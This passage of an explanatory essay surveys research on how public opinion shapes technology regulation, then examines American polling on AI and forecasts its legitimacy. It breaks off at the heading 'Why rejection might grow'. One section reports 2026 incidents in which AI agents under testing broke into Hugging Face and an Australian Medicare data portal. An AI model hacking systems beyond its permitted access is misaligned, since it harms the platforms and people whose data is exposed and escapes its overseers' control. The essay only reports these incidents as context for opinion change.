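Strict rules may not come from public argument. Montpetit, Rothmayr Allison and Varone (2005), in *Institutional Vulnerability to Social Constructions*, studied six democracies and found that governments were more likely to restrict advantaged groups, such as doctors, where policymakers mainly negotiated with each other than where they mainly addressed the public. This finding is in tension with Rothmayr's account of Germany, in which public campaigns pushed the government towards stricter rules.

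Research on doctors' influence over reproductive policy is also mixed. *The Challenges of Abortion and Assisted Reproductive Technologies Policies in Europe* (2009) finds that strong public controversy forced doctors to compromise by allying with either the women's movement or opponents of abortion. *Policy Struggle on Reproduction* (2012), on France and Switzerland, finds that doctors gained influence and that the anti-abortion movement gradually lost it. Doctors may be gaining influence in the long run but still losing particular votes. For example, the Swiss law of 1998 banned egg donation and the genetic testing of IVF embryos against the wishes of medical associations.

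Political scientists have also studied why some countries argue about morality so much more than others. *Morality Politics in Western Europe*, edited by Isabelle Engeli, Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Lars Thorup Larsen, argues that issues such as abortion cause major conflict only where religious and secular parties already compete, because parties elsewhere have nothing to gain from taking them up (summarised in Thomson 2013, *Book Review*). *The Two Worlds of Morality Politics*, by Green-Pedersen, Engeli and Larsen, uses evidence from Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Denmark and Britain.

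Strong religious parties do not always produce restrictive laws. By the early 2010s, the Netherlands and Spain, which had such parties, were more permissive on a range of moral issues than Britain and Denmark, which did not. This is probably because secular parties in the Netherlands and Spain campaigned for change to attack their religious rivals, while nobody in Britain and Denmark had much reason to reopen these issues.

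German embryo policy is hard to explain this way, because the secular left demanded more restrictions than the Christian Democrats. Hurka (2018) argues that the model should also consider where politicians settle an issue, especially whether they leave it to party politics. That addition seems useful, because when Germany voted on stem cell research in 2002, members of parliament sponsored rival proposals with colleagues from other parties.

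In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel looked beyond moral disputes and compared how Europe and the United States regulated health, safety and environmental risks from food, chemicals, air pollution and consumer products. American rules were often stricter from 1960 to 1990, and European ones have often been stricter since. Vogel attributes the reversal to changes in public pressure, in the views of influential officials and in how much evidence governments required before acting. On this account, GM crops faced strict rules in Europe partly because they arrived in the 1990s. A forecaster in 1980 who relied only on the stricter American record would have wrongly expected the United States to regulate GM crops more strictly than Europe.

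But Vogel chose prominent disputes, which made Europe and the United States look more different than they were. A random sample shows a weaker pattern. In a 2005 study, James Hammitt and colleagues compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random and coded how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average, though there was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990. For most risks, relative strictness did not follow Vogel's pattern, and the most common trend was no change.

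### How often policy follows public opinion

Political scientists have also tested whether governments follow public opinion on hundreds of issues, most of them unrelated to technology. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. They also found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but warned against concluding that American government is responsive in every case.

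Politicians have the most reason to listen to the public on prominent issues, so studying only those issues may overstate the public's influence. The sociologist Paul Burstein therefore argues for studying a representative sample of policies, including little-known ones. The table of six technologies has the same problem, since most people have heard of all six.

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated opinion on 39 policies in each American state and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched what the majority wanted only half the time. Both can be true. Suppose that support for a ban ranges from 51% to 69% across ten states, in steps of two points, and that a state passes the ban only if support exceeds 60%. The level of support then perfectly predicts which states pass the ban, but five of the ten have no ban even though most people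 there want one.

Other studies found a slightly closer match. Matsusaka (2025) found that the legislators he studied voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. *Responding to whom?* (Rasmussen and Otjes, 2024) cites a European study that found policy matched majority opinion in 63% of cases. Guessing between two outcomes would be right about half the time, so knowing majority opinion improves a forecast of the law only slightly.

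Such studies can't show that opinion caused the policy, because voters may have elected people who already agreed with them, or politicians may have persuaded the public. Rasmussen and Otjes addressed this problem with an experiment on more than 2,000 elected politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands. Each read about an imaginary plan for a wind farm, and the researchers randomly varied the share of voters said to support it, from 35% to 65%. Higher public support made politicians considerably more willing to vote for the plan. The views of business and environmental groups mattered less, and mainly swayed politicians who already shared a group's outlook. The experiment probably understates the power of interest groups, because it only mentioned their opinions in a sentence, and real groups can do much more to influence politicians.

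Researchers dispute whose opinion influences policy. The political scientist Martin Gilens compared public support for 1,779 proposed American policies with what the government did within four years. He concluded that when rich and poor disagreed, policy matched the preferences of the rich and had almost no relationship to everyone else's. Enns (2026) reanalysed the same data in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* and found that this conclusion depended on Gilens examining only proposals on which the groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. That choice can hide a relationship between support and policy that exists both among proposals the rich prefer and among those the poor prefer, a statistical effect called Simpson's paradox.

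Greater support among the public as a whole made a policy more likely to pass, even after accounting for the positions of business and other interest groups. Enns does not conclude that rich and poor have equal influence, because the views of middle-income and affluent Americans are so similar (a correlation of 0.94) that the data can't show which group politicians listened to.

This research measures whether people want a policy, so it doesn't quite show how well moral objections predict technology law. Polls on destroying frozen embryos suggest that many people who think a practice is wrong don't want it banned. Politicians can respond to an objection only once it becomes a demand for law, and some objectors never make that demand.

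Four years is also a short time. By Gilens's standard, the early objections to IVF would count as failures, and so would the 1995 fears about children online if success required a law that survived in court. Governments later acted on both. Public attention explains part of the delay. *Who Leads?* describes research in which Congress held more hearings on subjects such as health and the environment as the public came to rate them more important. People can object to a technology for decades without ranking it among the most important issues.

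### The Collingridge dilemma

The philosopher David Collingridge, whose work Orben applied to social media, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is a general reason why regulation comes at the wrong time. His example was a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Tarring the roads dealt with the dust, but nobody then could have planned for a society built around driving.

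To deal with this problem, Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes can be found and corrected. He did not think better forecasts would solve it.

The internet fits the first half of the dilemma well. In 1996 Congress was thinking about pornography and message boards, and could hardly have written rules for social networks that did not exist. But people could know that IVF might involve discarding embryos, or ask whether a heart donor was dead, before seeing the effects of either technology. People who object in principle may have nothing more to learn by waiting. That helps explain how governments could ban human cloning before anyone had done it.

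Some evidence also supports the second half, that control gets harder with time. By 2024 IVF was so established that Alabama's conservative legislature protected clinics within weeks of the court ruling on frozen embryos. Australia's minimum age for social media did little in its first months to reduce use by under-16s. The EU also went on approving GM crops for the animal feed that its livestock industry depends on.

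How hard a technology is to control seems to depend less on how long people have used it than on what they would lose without it. Doctors had practised variolation for more than a century when Parliament banned it in 1840, but they could give it up because vaccination did the same job more safely. Parliament also let parents opt out of compulsory vaccination decades after it began.

The dilemma also leaves out that laws can become hard to change. Rothmayr found that when Germany and Switzerland regulated stem cell research in the 2000s, both largely kept the limits they had set for IVF. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, wanted looser rules, but in 2002 parliament kept its ban on destroying embryos and let scientists use only imported cell lines, under strict conditions. Switzerland did let scientists take stem cells from leftover embryos, and 66.4% of voters approved that law in 2004.

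If early laws last, acting before a technology's effects are known is also risky, because a mistaken rule can be hard to remove, just as a harmful technology can. America's Section 230, which Congress passed when few people were online, still protects some of the world's largest companies.

Early laws don't always last. Germany has allowed genetic testing of IVF embryos in serious cases since 2011, and Switzerland legalised such testing in 2017. *Regulating Biomedicine*, by Varone, Engeli and Rothmayr Allison, covers ten countries, where some governments loosened strict fertility laws and others tightened permissive ones. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the first law which way the next will go.

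### Regulation can change the objections

Laws can also influence moral objections, as a case from Switzerland suggests. In 1992, 73.8% of voters approved constitutional limits on reproductive technology. Opponents who found those limits too weak then launched an initiative to ban IVF and sperm donation altogether. Members of the lower house feared that a lenient law would help the initiative, so they insisted on prohibiting egg donation and embryo testing. Parliament passed the strict law in 1998, and 71.9% of voters rejected the ban in March 2000.

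The restrictions may have reassured voters enough to save IVF, as the politicians intended, but most Swiss voters might have rejected a ban anyway. Nobody can tell which from the result, because there was no vote under a lenient law to compare it with.

Polls after a law has passed are tricky for another reason. Soroka (2017) notes growing evidence that publics respond to changes in policy, although in some cases they are too ill-informed to do so. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compares this to a thermostat. In his model, the amount of additional policy people want is the level they would ideally have minus the level they think they already have:

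R = P* − P

Suppose someone wants regulation of a technology at level 7 on an invented 10-point scale, and it is at 4. If a new law raises it to 6, they want only one more point of regulation instead of three, but they still want level 7 and may object to the technology as much as ever. A pollster who asks whether the government should do more will record a large fall in concern, which people may mistake for growing moral acceptance.

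A ban can also prolong an objection by stopping people from gathering evidence that might answer it. Early objections to cloning may seem to have predicted the law well partly because the law prevented people from testing them.

These effects make it risky to judge past objections by present opinion. Germans now tend to view fertility treatment favourably, but Germany has one of the strictest embryo laws in Europe. In the 1980s Greens, feminists and churches, all critical of IVF, pushed the government towards stricter rules, although the Greens still thought its bill too weak. Someone who compared only today's polls with today's laws might miss the influence of those moral objections.

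## How has opinion of AI moved as its use has grown?

Pollsters began asking a repeated question about AI before it was widely used, unlike with heart transplants or the internet. Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the answers, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), with figures on use from its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

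| Share of American adults | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Use ChatGPT | not yet released | no figure | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
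| Use any chatbot | no figure | no figure | no figure | 33% | no figure | 49% |

The figures on use come from surveys in the same years but not always the same months, and Pew reworded those questions in 2026.

Concern about AI rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has hardly moved since. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but the result was almost the same as in 2022, and the wording has not changed since then.

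In 2023, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 18% had used ChatGPT, so most of those concerned (at least 34% of adults) had never tried it. Over the next three years, the share using ChatGPT more than doubled, while concern stayed between 50% and 52%. Bailey's account predicts the early concern, but that concern has not faded as use has grown.

### Young and old moved in opposite directions

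Concern has been steady since 2023 only because changes in different age groups cancelled out:

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

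Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 50 are the most likely to use chatbots (63% do), so concern has grown most in a group that uses AI heavily.

Worry about jobs is one likely reason. The share of adults under thirty who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But they seem less worried about their current jobs than people aged 30 to 49 are. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of people aged 18 to 29 worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of the older group. Young people may be thinking of careers they have not started yet.

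Democrats and Republicans have also moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest hardly changed between late 2024 and August 2026, but fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

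The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, so people may have been judging the government as much as the technology. Pew's figures fit this explanation. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. The parties still agree on much of the policy. In a Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

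### Other questions show more movement

Two other poll series suggest that opinion did not settle in 2023. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

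In the Quinnipiac poll, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, which matched most of the increase in "more harm" answers. "More good" answers fell by only four points. On balance, people who had been undecided moved against AI, the reverse of what happened with embryo donation in Australia.

Use of AI grew throughout this period. In the same Quinnipiac polls, the share of respondents who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. But one measure of opinion stayed level, another fell and recovered, and a third got worse, so more use does not seem to move opinion in a consistent direction.

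These figures are all American, and *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the United States stood out for its scepticism in a survey of 25 countries. But Swiss acceptance of AI also fell between 2022 and 2023, so the early shift was not only American.

### What the latest polls asked

Several polls produced striking headlines in the autumn of 2026. They include a Quinnipiac University poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a survey by the research centre AP-NORC (summarised in Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and an Ipsos poll reported by ABC News (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Pew published its June results in August.

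| Pollster and date of interviews | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac, September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
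| AP-NORC, September | Is AI in the United States developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

Surveys of American opinion on AI differ partly because they offer different answer options. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and shows that many people chose a middle answer when they could. Pew offered one and ABC's poll apparently did not, which is probably why 9% were positive in Pew's survey and 42% in ABC's. But in all five surveys, more people were negative than positive.

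The results on human extinction depend even more on the question asked. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a threat they think very unlikely, so the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll is weak evidence of how many people expect a catastrophe. In ABC's poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. People may say that extinction is likely without quite believing it, or may not think their vote could affect it.

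More Americans want AI development to slow down than want it to stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% said AI companies should slow down, while 30% said they should halt development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These objections are mostly conditional, since people who want safety standards or a slower pace want companies to change how they develop AI.

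As with the internet, people view AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In ABC's poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. Expectations also differ by area. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to do harm there. For privacy and data security, 6% expected it to help and 69% expected harm.

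Few people trust those who control AI, which matters for its descriptive legitimacy. In September, 24% told Quinnipiac they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. In March, only 5% had said that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, the same as a year earlier, while the share saying these leaders did not represent them had risen from 37% to 47%. Trust in politicians to handle AI is also low. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

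But trust in companies to use AI responsibly has not clearly fallen since 2023. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 or 2024. In both 2024 and 2026, Pew found that 59% lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

### Do people think AI is wrong?

None of those questions measures moral acceptance. Someone can worry about AI, expect it to do harm and want it slowed down, yet still think it permissible to build and use. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked about morality more directly in a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. The table adds up all degrees of agreement and disagreement:

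| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |
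| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Creating AI is a matter of right and wrong | 24.2% | 36.8% | 39.0% |

About a quarter of Americans objected to creating AI whatever its benefits. That is about half the share who are more concerned than excited about AI. At least a third expected AI to cross forbidden boundaries but did not agree that creating it was wrong. They may object to particular uses, or think AI can be kept from crossing those boundaries.

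The answers are noisy. Slightly more people said that creating AI was wrong regardless of its benefits than said it was a matter of right and wrong, so some must have agreed with the first statement without seeing it as a moral one. Only 7.1% strongly agreed with the first statement. It also doesn't mention risk, so some who agreed may be afraid of AI and might change their minds if they came to think it was safe.

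Even so, objection in principle seems rarer for AI than for GM food. In the 2019 figures from Inbar and colleagues, 53% of Americans were absolutists who wanted a ban on genetic engineering. The questions differ, and wanting a ban is, if anything, a stronger position than calling something wrong. But *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that people who do oppose AI may be just as rigid.

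People's moral judgements also depend heavily on what the AI is for. In an older survey, YouGov's *AI Technologies*, Americans said whether various uses were always, sometimes or never morally acceptable:

| Use of AI | Always | Sometimes | Never | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and reporting illegal content online | 31% | 37% | 15% | 17% |
| Helping with homework | 15% | 35% | 33% | 17% |
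| Assisting decisions during medical procedures | 11% | 36% | 28% | 24% |
| Helping judges deliver verdicts | 8% | 20% | 49% | 23% |
| Determining college admissions | 6% | 20% | 54% | 19% |
| Creating deepfakes in journalism | 6% | 11% | 63% | 20% |

Opposition was strongest to uses that deceive people or help decide what happens to them. An answer of "never" may not be an objection in principle. Someone might rule out AI in court because they expect it to make mistakes, and YouGov did not ask people to imagine a system that made none.

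Neither survey includes a repeated moral question, so neither shows whether moral acceptance of AI has risen or fallen. The record of whether Americans feel concerned about AI has six data points, but there is no comparable record of whether they think AI is wrong.

### Heavy users are more hopeful but want the same rules

The Annenberg survey divides people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had done so between once and a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day. These are the results for June and July 2026:

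| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the United States over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will have a negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's overall impact, but they were just as worried about privacy and almost as supportive of regulation. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI. Even if use makes people more favourable to AI, it does not seem to remove their specific objections.

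*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) suggests that comparing people with and without experience of AI may give insight into how acceptance will change as experience spreads. This is risky because people move between the two groups, as the Annenberg data show. Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February or March and again in June or July. Over those four months, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month grew from 16% to 21%. The share of these non-users expecting AI to have a negative impact rose from 46% to 54%, while among light users it fell from 47% to 40%. Both changes could have happened without anyone changing their mind if some sceptical light users stopped using AI.

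Some people may avoid chatbots on moral grounds, but we don't know how many. Pew Research Center (2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons, none of which was that using a chatbot is wrong. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said they did not know how to use chatbots.

General opinion changed little among people who were surveyed twice. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative fell from 42% to 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.64, so many people gave a different answer the second time, but their changes largely cancelled out.

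### Did the incidents of 2026 change minds?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported the next month that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Information Age reported that another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Thousands of people had left organ donor registries within days because of one Kentucky patient's story, so these incidents could plausibly have triggered a similar reaction against AI.

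The best available before-and-after comparison shows no effect. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. Sampling error could hide a rise of about four points. The question is also a poor test, because someone alarmed by AI agents breaking into computer systems might still expect AI to be useful at home and at work.

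Americans were already uneasy about the pace of AI development. Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. AP-NORC's figure of 64% in late September shows no clear rise, though the three questions differed.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, however, describes the kind of increase that Quinnipiac did not find. In ABC's October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, a larger share than for job losses or any other danger reported. The summer's news may have contributed to that figure, but ABC gives no earlier one for comparison.

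The incidents may have affected the parties differently. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have reassured his supporters. But the two pollsters use different methods, and Republicans had been growing less worried since 2023.

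Quinnipiac found in September that, even after the break-in, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents doing so, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. None of these polls shows how Australians reacted to the Medicare breach.

### The revolt against data centres

Opinion has changed fastest on data centres. These buildings house the computers that run AI, and they use large amounts of electricity and often water. In the Annenberg survey, the share of respondents who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and the share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%.

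Opposition to the buildings rose by about 12.5 points among people interviewed both times, which shows that people changed their minds. Their general view of AI stayed about the same. Opposition rose about as much among heavy users of AI, from 48% to 60%.

Opposition rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so partisan sorting can't explain the increase either.

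Many of the objections are about local effects. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opposed, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason and 64% cited water use. Annenberg's figure for opposition at about the same time was lower, probably because 30% of its respondents chose "neither". A company could answer many of these objections by paying for its own power supply and using little water, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who opposes a data centre because of what the AI inside it will do.

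Two interviews four months apart can't show whether the change will last, and Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes of mind don't last. But opposition was still high in October, when ABC's poll found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities.

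## What can the past cases predict about the legitimacy of advanced AI?

Reference-class forecasting starts with past cases that resemble the new one. The forecaster counts how often those cases had a particular outcome, then adjusts that rate for what is different this time. Extending the latest poll could produce a badly wrong forecast, because opinion can change quickly. Opposition to local data centres, for example, rose by twelve points in four months.

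### Counting the five cases

Broad acceptance has lasted for two of the five technologies, IVF and organ transplants. GM crops never gained it in most of Europe, vaccination has lost some of it, and many people who like having the internet themselves doubt that it is good for society. With only five cases, the underlying rate of lasting acceptance could be much higher or lower than 40%.

To express this uncertainty, call the underlying rate p and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before looking at the cases (a uniform prior). The chance of seeing two lasting acceptances and three other outcomes is proportional to:

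p² × (1 − p)³

The average of all values of p, weighted by this expression, is (2 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 43%. The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The middle 95% of the weight lies between about 12% and 78%.

The answer also depends on what counts as lasting acceptance. There is a good argument for counting vaccination, because few American parents call themselves anti-vaccine and much of the lost support was for mandates. The internet also counts under a strict definition of moral acceptance, since hardly anyone seems to think using it is wrong.

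| Cases counted as lasting acceptance | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF and transplants | (2 + 1) / (5 + 2) | 43% | 12% to 78% |
| The same, plus vaccination | (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) | 57% | 22% to 88% |
| The same, plus vaccination and the internet | (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) | 71% | 36% to 96% |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the five cases are a random sample from a pool that also includes AI. This sample has a selection effect, because all five technologies came into wide use. Adding human cloning as a sixth case and counting it as a failure lowers the first estimate from 43% to 38%.

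The outcomes also depend on when they are judged. In 2001, when nearly all Americans valued childhood vaccination and social media barely existed, an observer would have counted four successes out of five. A Dane in the 1980s would probably have counted transplants as contested. Some of today's outcomes will presumably also look temporary by 2050.

### How AI compares with each technology

The table compares AI with the five technologies on features that seem to have affected opinion.

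| Technology | Who benefits | Can people refuse it? | Who controls it | Possible harm to others | Does it stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Infertile patients | Yes | Doctors and clinics | Embryos, if they count | Mostly, though clinics add new uses |
| Vaccination | The child and people nearby | Often only with an exemption | Governments and doctors | More from refusal than from use | Each vaccine does, but the schedule changes |
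| Organ transplants | Very ill patients | Yes | Hospitals | The donor, if not really dead | Mostly |
| GM crops | Mainly farmers and seed companies | Hard without labels | Seed companies | Disputed damage to the environment | Mostly |
| Internet | Users and platforms | Increasingly hard | A few large companies | Children, and people whose data companies collect | No |
| Advanced AI | Users, employers and AI companies | Hard when an employer or government uses it | A few large companies | Workers who lose jobs, victims of cyberattacks | No, it changes within months |

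In the two clearest successes, IVF and transplants, an identifiable patient benefits, other people can decline to take part, and the procedure stays much the same for decades. AI has only the first of these features, and only in part, which is a reason to put its chances below 43%. Unlike GM food, though, AI usually gives its users something they want, which helps its chances. Of the past cases, AI is most like the internet overall.

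This comparison is only a rough guide. Anyone who picks features after learning how five cases turned out can find some that fit.

The last column of the table matters most for a long forecast. People in 1981 and 2001 judged much the same IVF procedure, but someone who approves of a chatbot in 2026 has not judged a system that manages a company or acts for weeks without supervision. In four experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as autonomous made AI in general seem more threatening, and had a larger effect than describing it as sentient, but it did not change what policies people wanted.

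Describing the AI as sentient did more to make people think that it deserves moral consideration. People could therefore raise a new objection to future systems, that companies mistreat the AI itself. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) warns against extrapolating from current surveys about this, because few people have thought about it deeply. He still thinks surveys are worth running now, partly because they could show that political factions already disagree, which would suggest that the issue may become more partisan.

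### Accepting AI's use, its makers and its authority

People can accept the use of AI while distrusting the companies that make it or believing that AI should not have authority, the power to make decisions that bind other people. About half of American adults use chatbots, but Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control.

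None of the five older technologies made decisions about people, so the base rate is hardly relevant to AI authority. Experiments are a better guide. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2020 German study in which people considered AI less legitimate than human officials overall. They found it more legitimate when it supported a human decision, but they consistently rejected decisions made by AI alone.

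A British experiment suggests that good performance may not solve this problem. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had about 1,200 people read descriptions of the state handling taxes, welfare applications and bail. Some described human officials, and others described AI doing routine work with clear benefits. Reading about the beneficial AI raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised their sense of having lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

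Other versions described the same benefits but added a warning, for example that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise. Among people who read that warning, 82% felt a loss of control, compared with 45% of those who read about human officials, and trust fell below the level for human officials. Warnings that people could not understand or challenge the AI's decisions had similar effects. The researchers call the danger "failure by success", meaning that governments expand AI because it works, and the expansion then makes people notice how little control they have.

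The experiment shows how people react to a warning, but not whether they would notice the problem without one. Most Americans, for example, could not tell when they were eating GM food. The experiment also did not warn any participants about the faults of human officials.

People may object less if AI only enforces rules that humans have made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes in policing a clothing company's labour practices. On a scale where 0 favoured the human and 100 the AI, the average answer was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be.

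Both averages are below 50, so people leaned towards the human in both jobs. In earlier experiments in the series, people responded better to companies with an AI enforcer than to companies with a human one. But the human in those experiments was an executive at a firm that rewarded executives for profit, so people may have been rejecting a conflict of interest more than welcoming AI. When people learned that the AI had previously put profit before ethics, their willingness to buy from the company fell from 4.85 to 3.49 on a seven-point scale. Distrust of AI companies could similarly make people less willing to accept AI authority.

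AI may make human decisions more legitimate. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a tool in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue and shows their answers alongside predicted support for each policy. Among 181 participants, the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant encountered decisions they disagreed with. The study was small and tested AI as a way to help people understand each other, so it does not show that they would accept an AI's ruling.

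### Why acceptance might rise

If AI followed the pattern of IVF in Australia and organ donation in Denmark, approval would grow over a decade or two as the benefits became familiar. AI starts with some advantages. Objections in principle seem rarer than for GM food, and trying ChatGPT made people more favourable to AI, at least briefly. A cure widely credited to AI could raise approval, as Louise Brown's birth did for IVF, and independent safety tests could reassure people, as Britain's licensing of embryo research may have done.

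The main evidence against this forecast is that Americans' use of ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026 while concern about AI stayed the same. Young adults' attitudes are also a problem for it, since 55% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026. If that share passes 60% by 2028, acceptance will probably be hindered as younger generations replace older ones.

### Why people might stay divided

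Opinion of AI could instead develop like opinion of the internet, which people kept using while they argued about its effects on society. Someone can have good experiences with AI and still not know whether it will destroy other people's jobs. CBS News found Americans optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and both expectations may prove correct. New AI systems also arrive before people have settled their disputes about the old ones.

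American vaccine mandates suggest how such a division could become partisan. According to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. That gives politicians a strong reason to take sides, but so far majorities in both parties want strict regulation. The forecast of lasting division would look wrong if Democrats and Republicans, young and old, all moved ten points in the same direction by 2028.

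### Why rejection might grow

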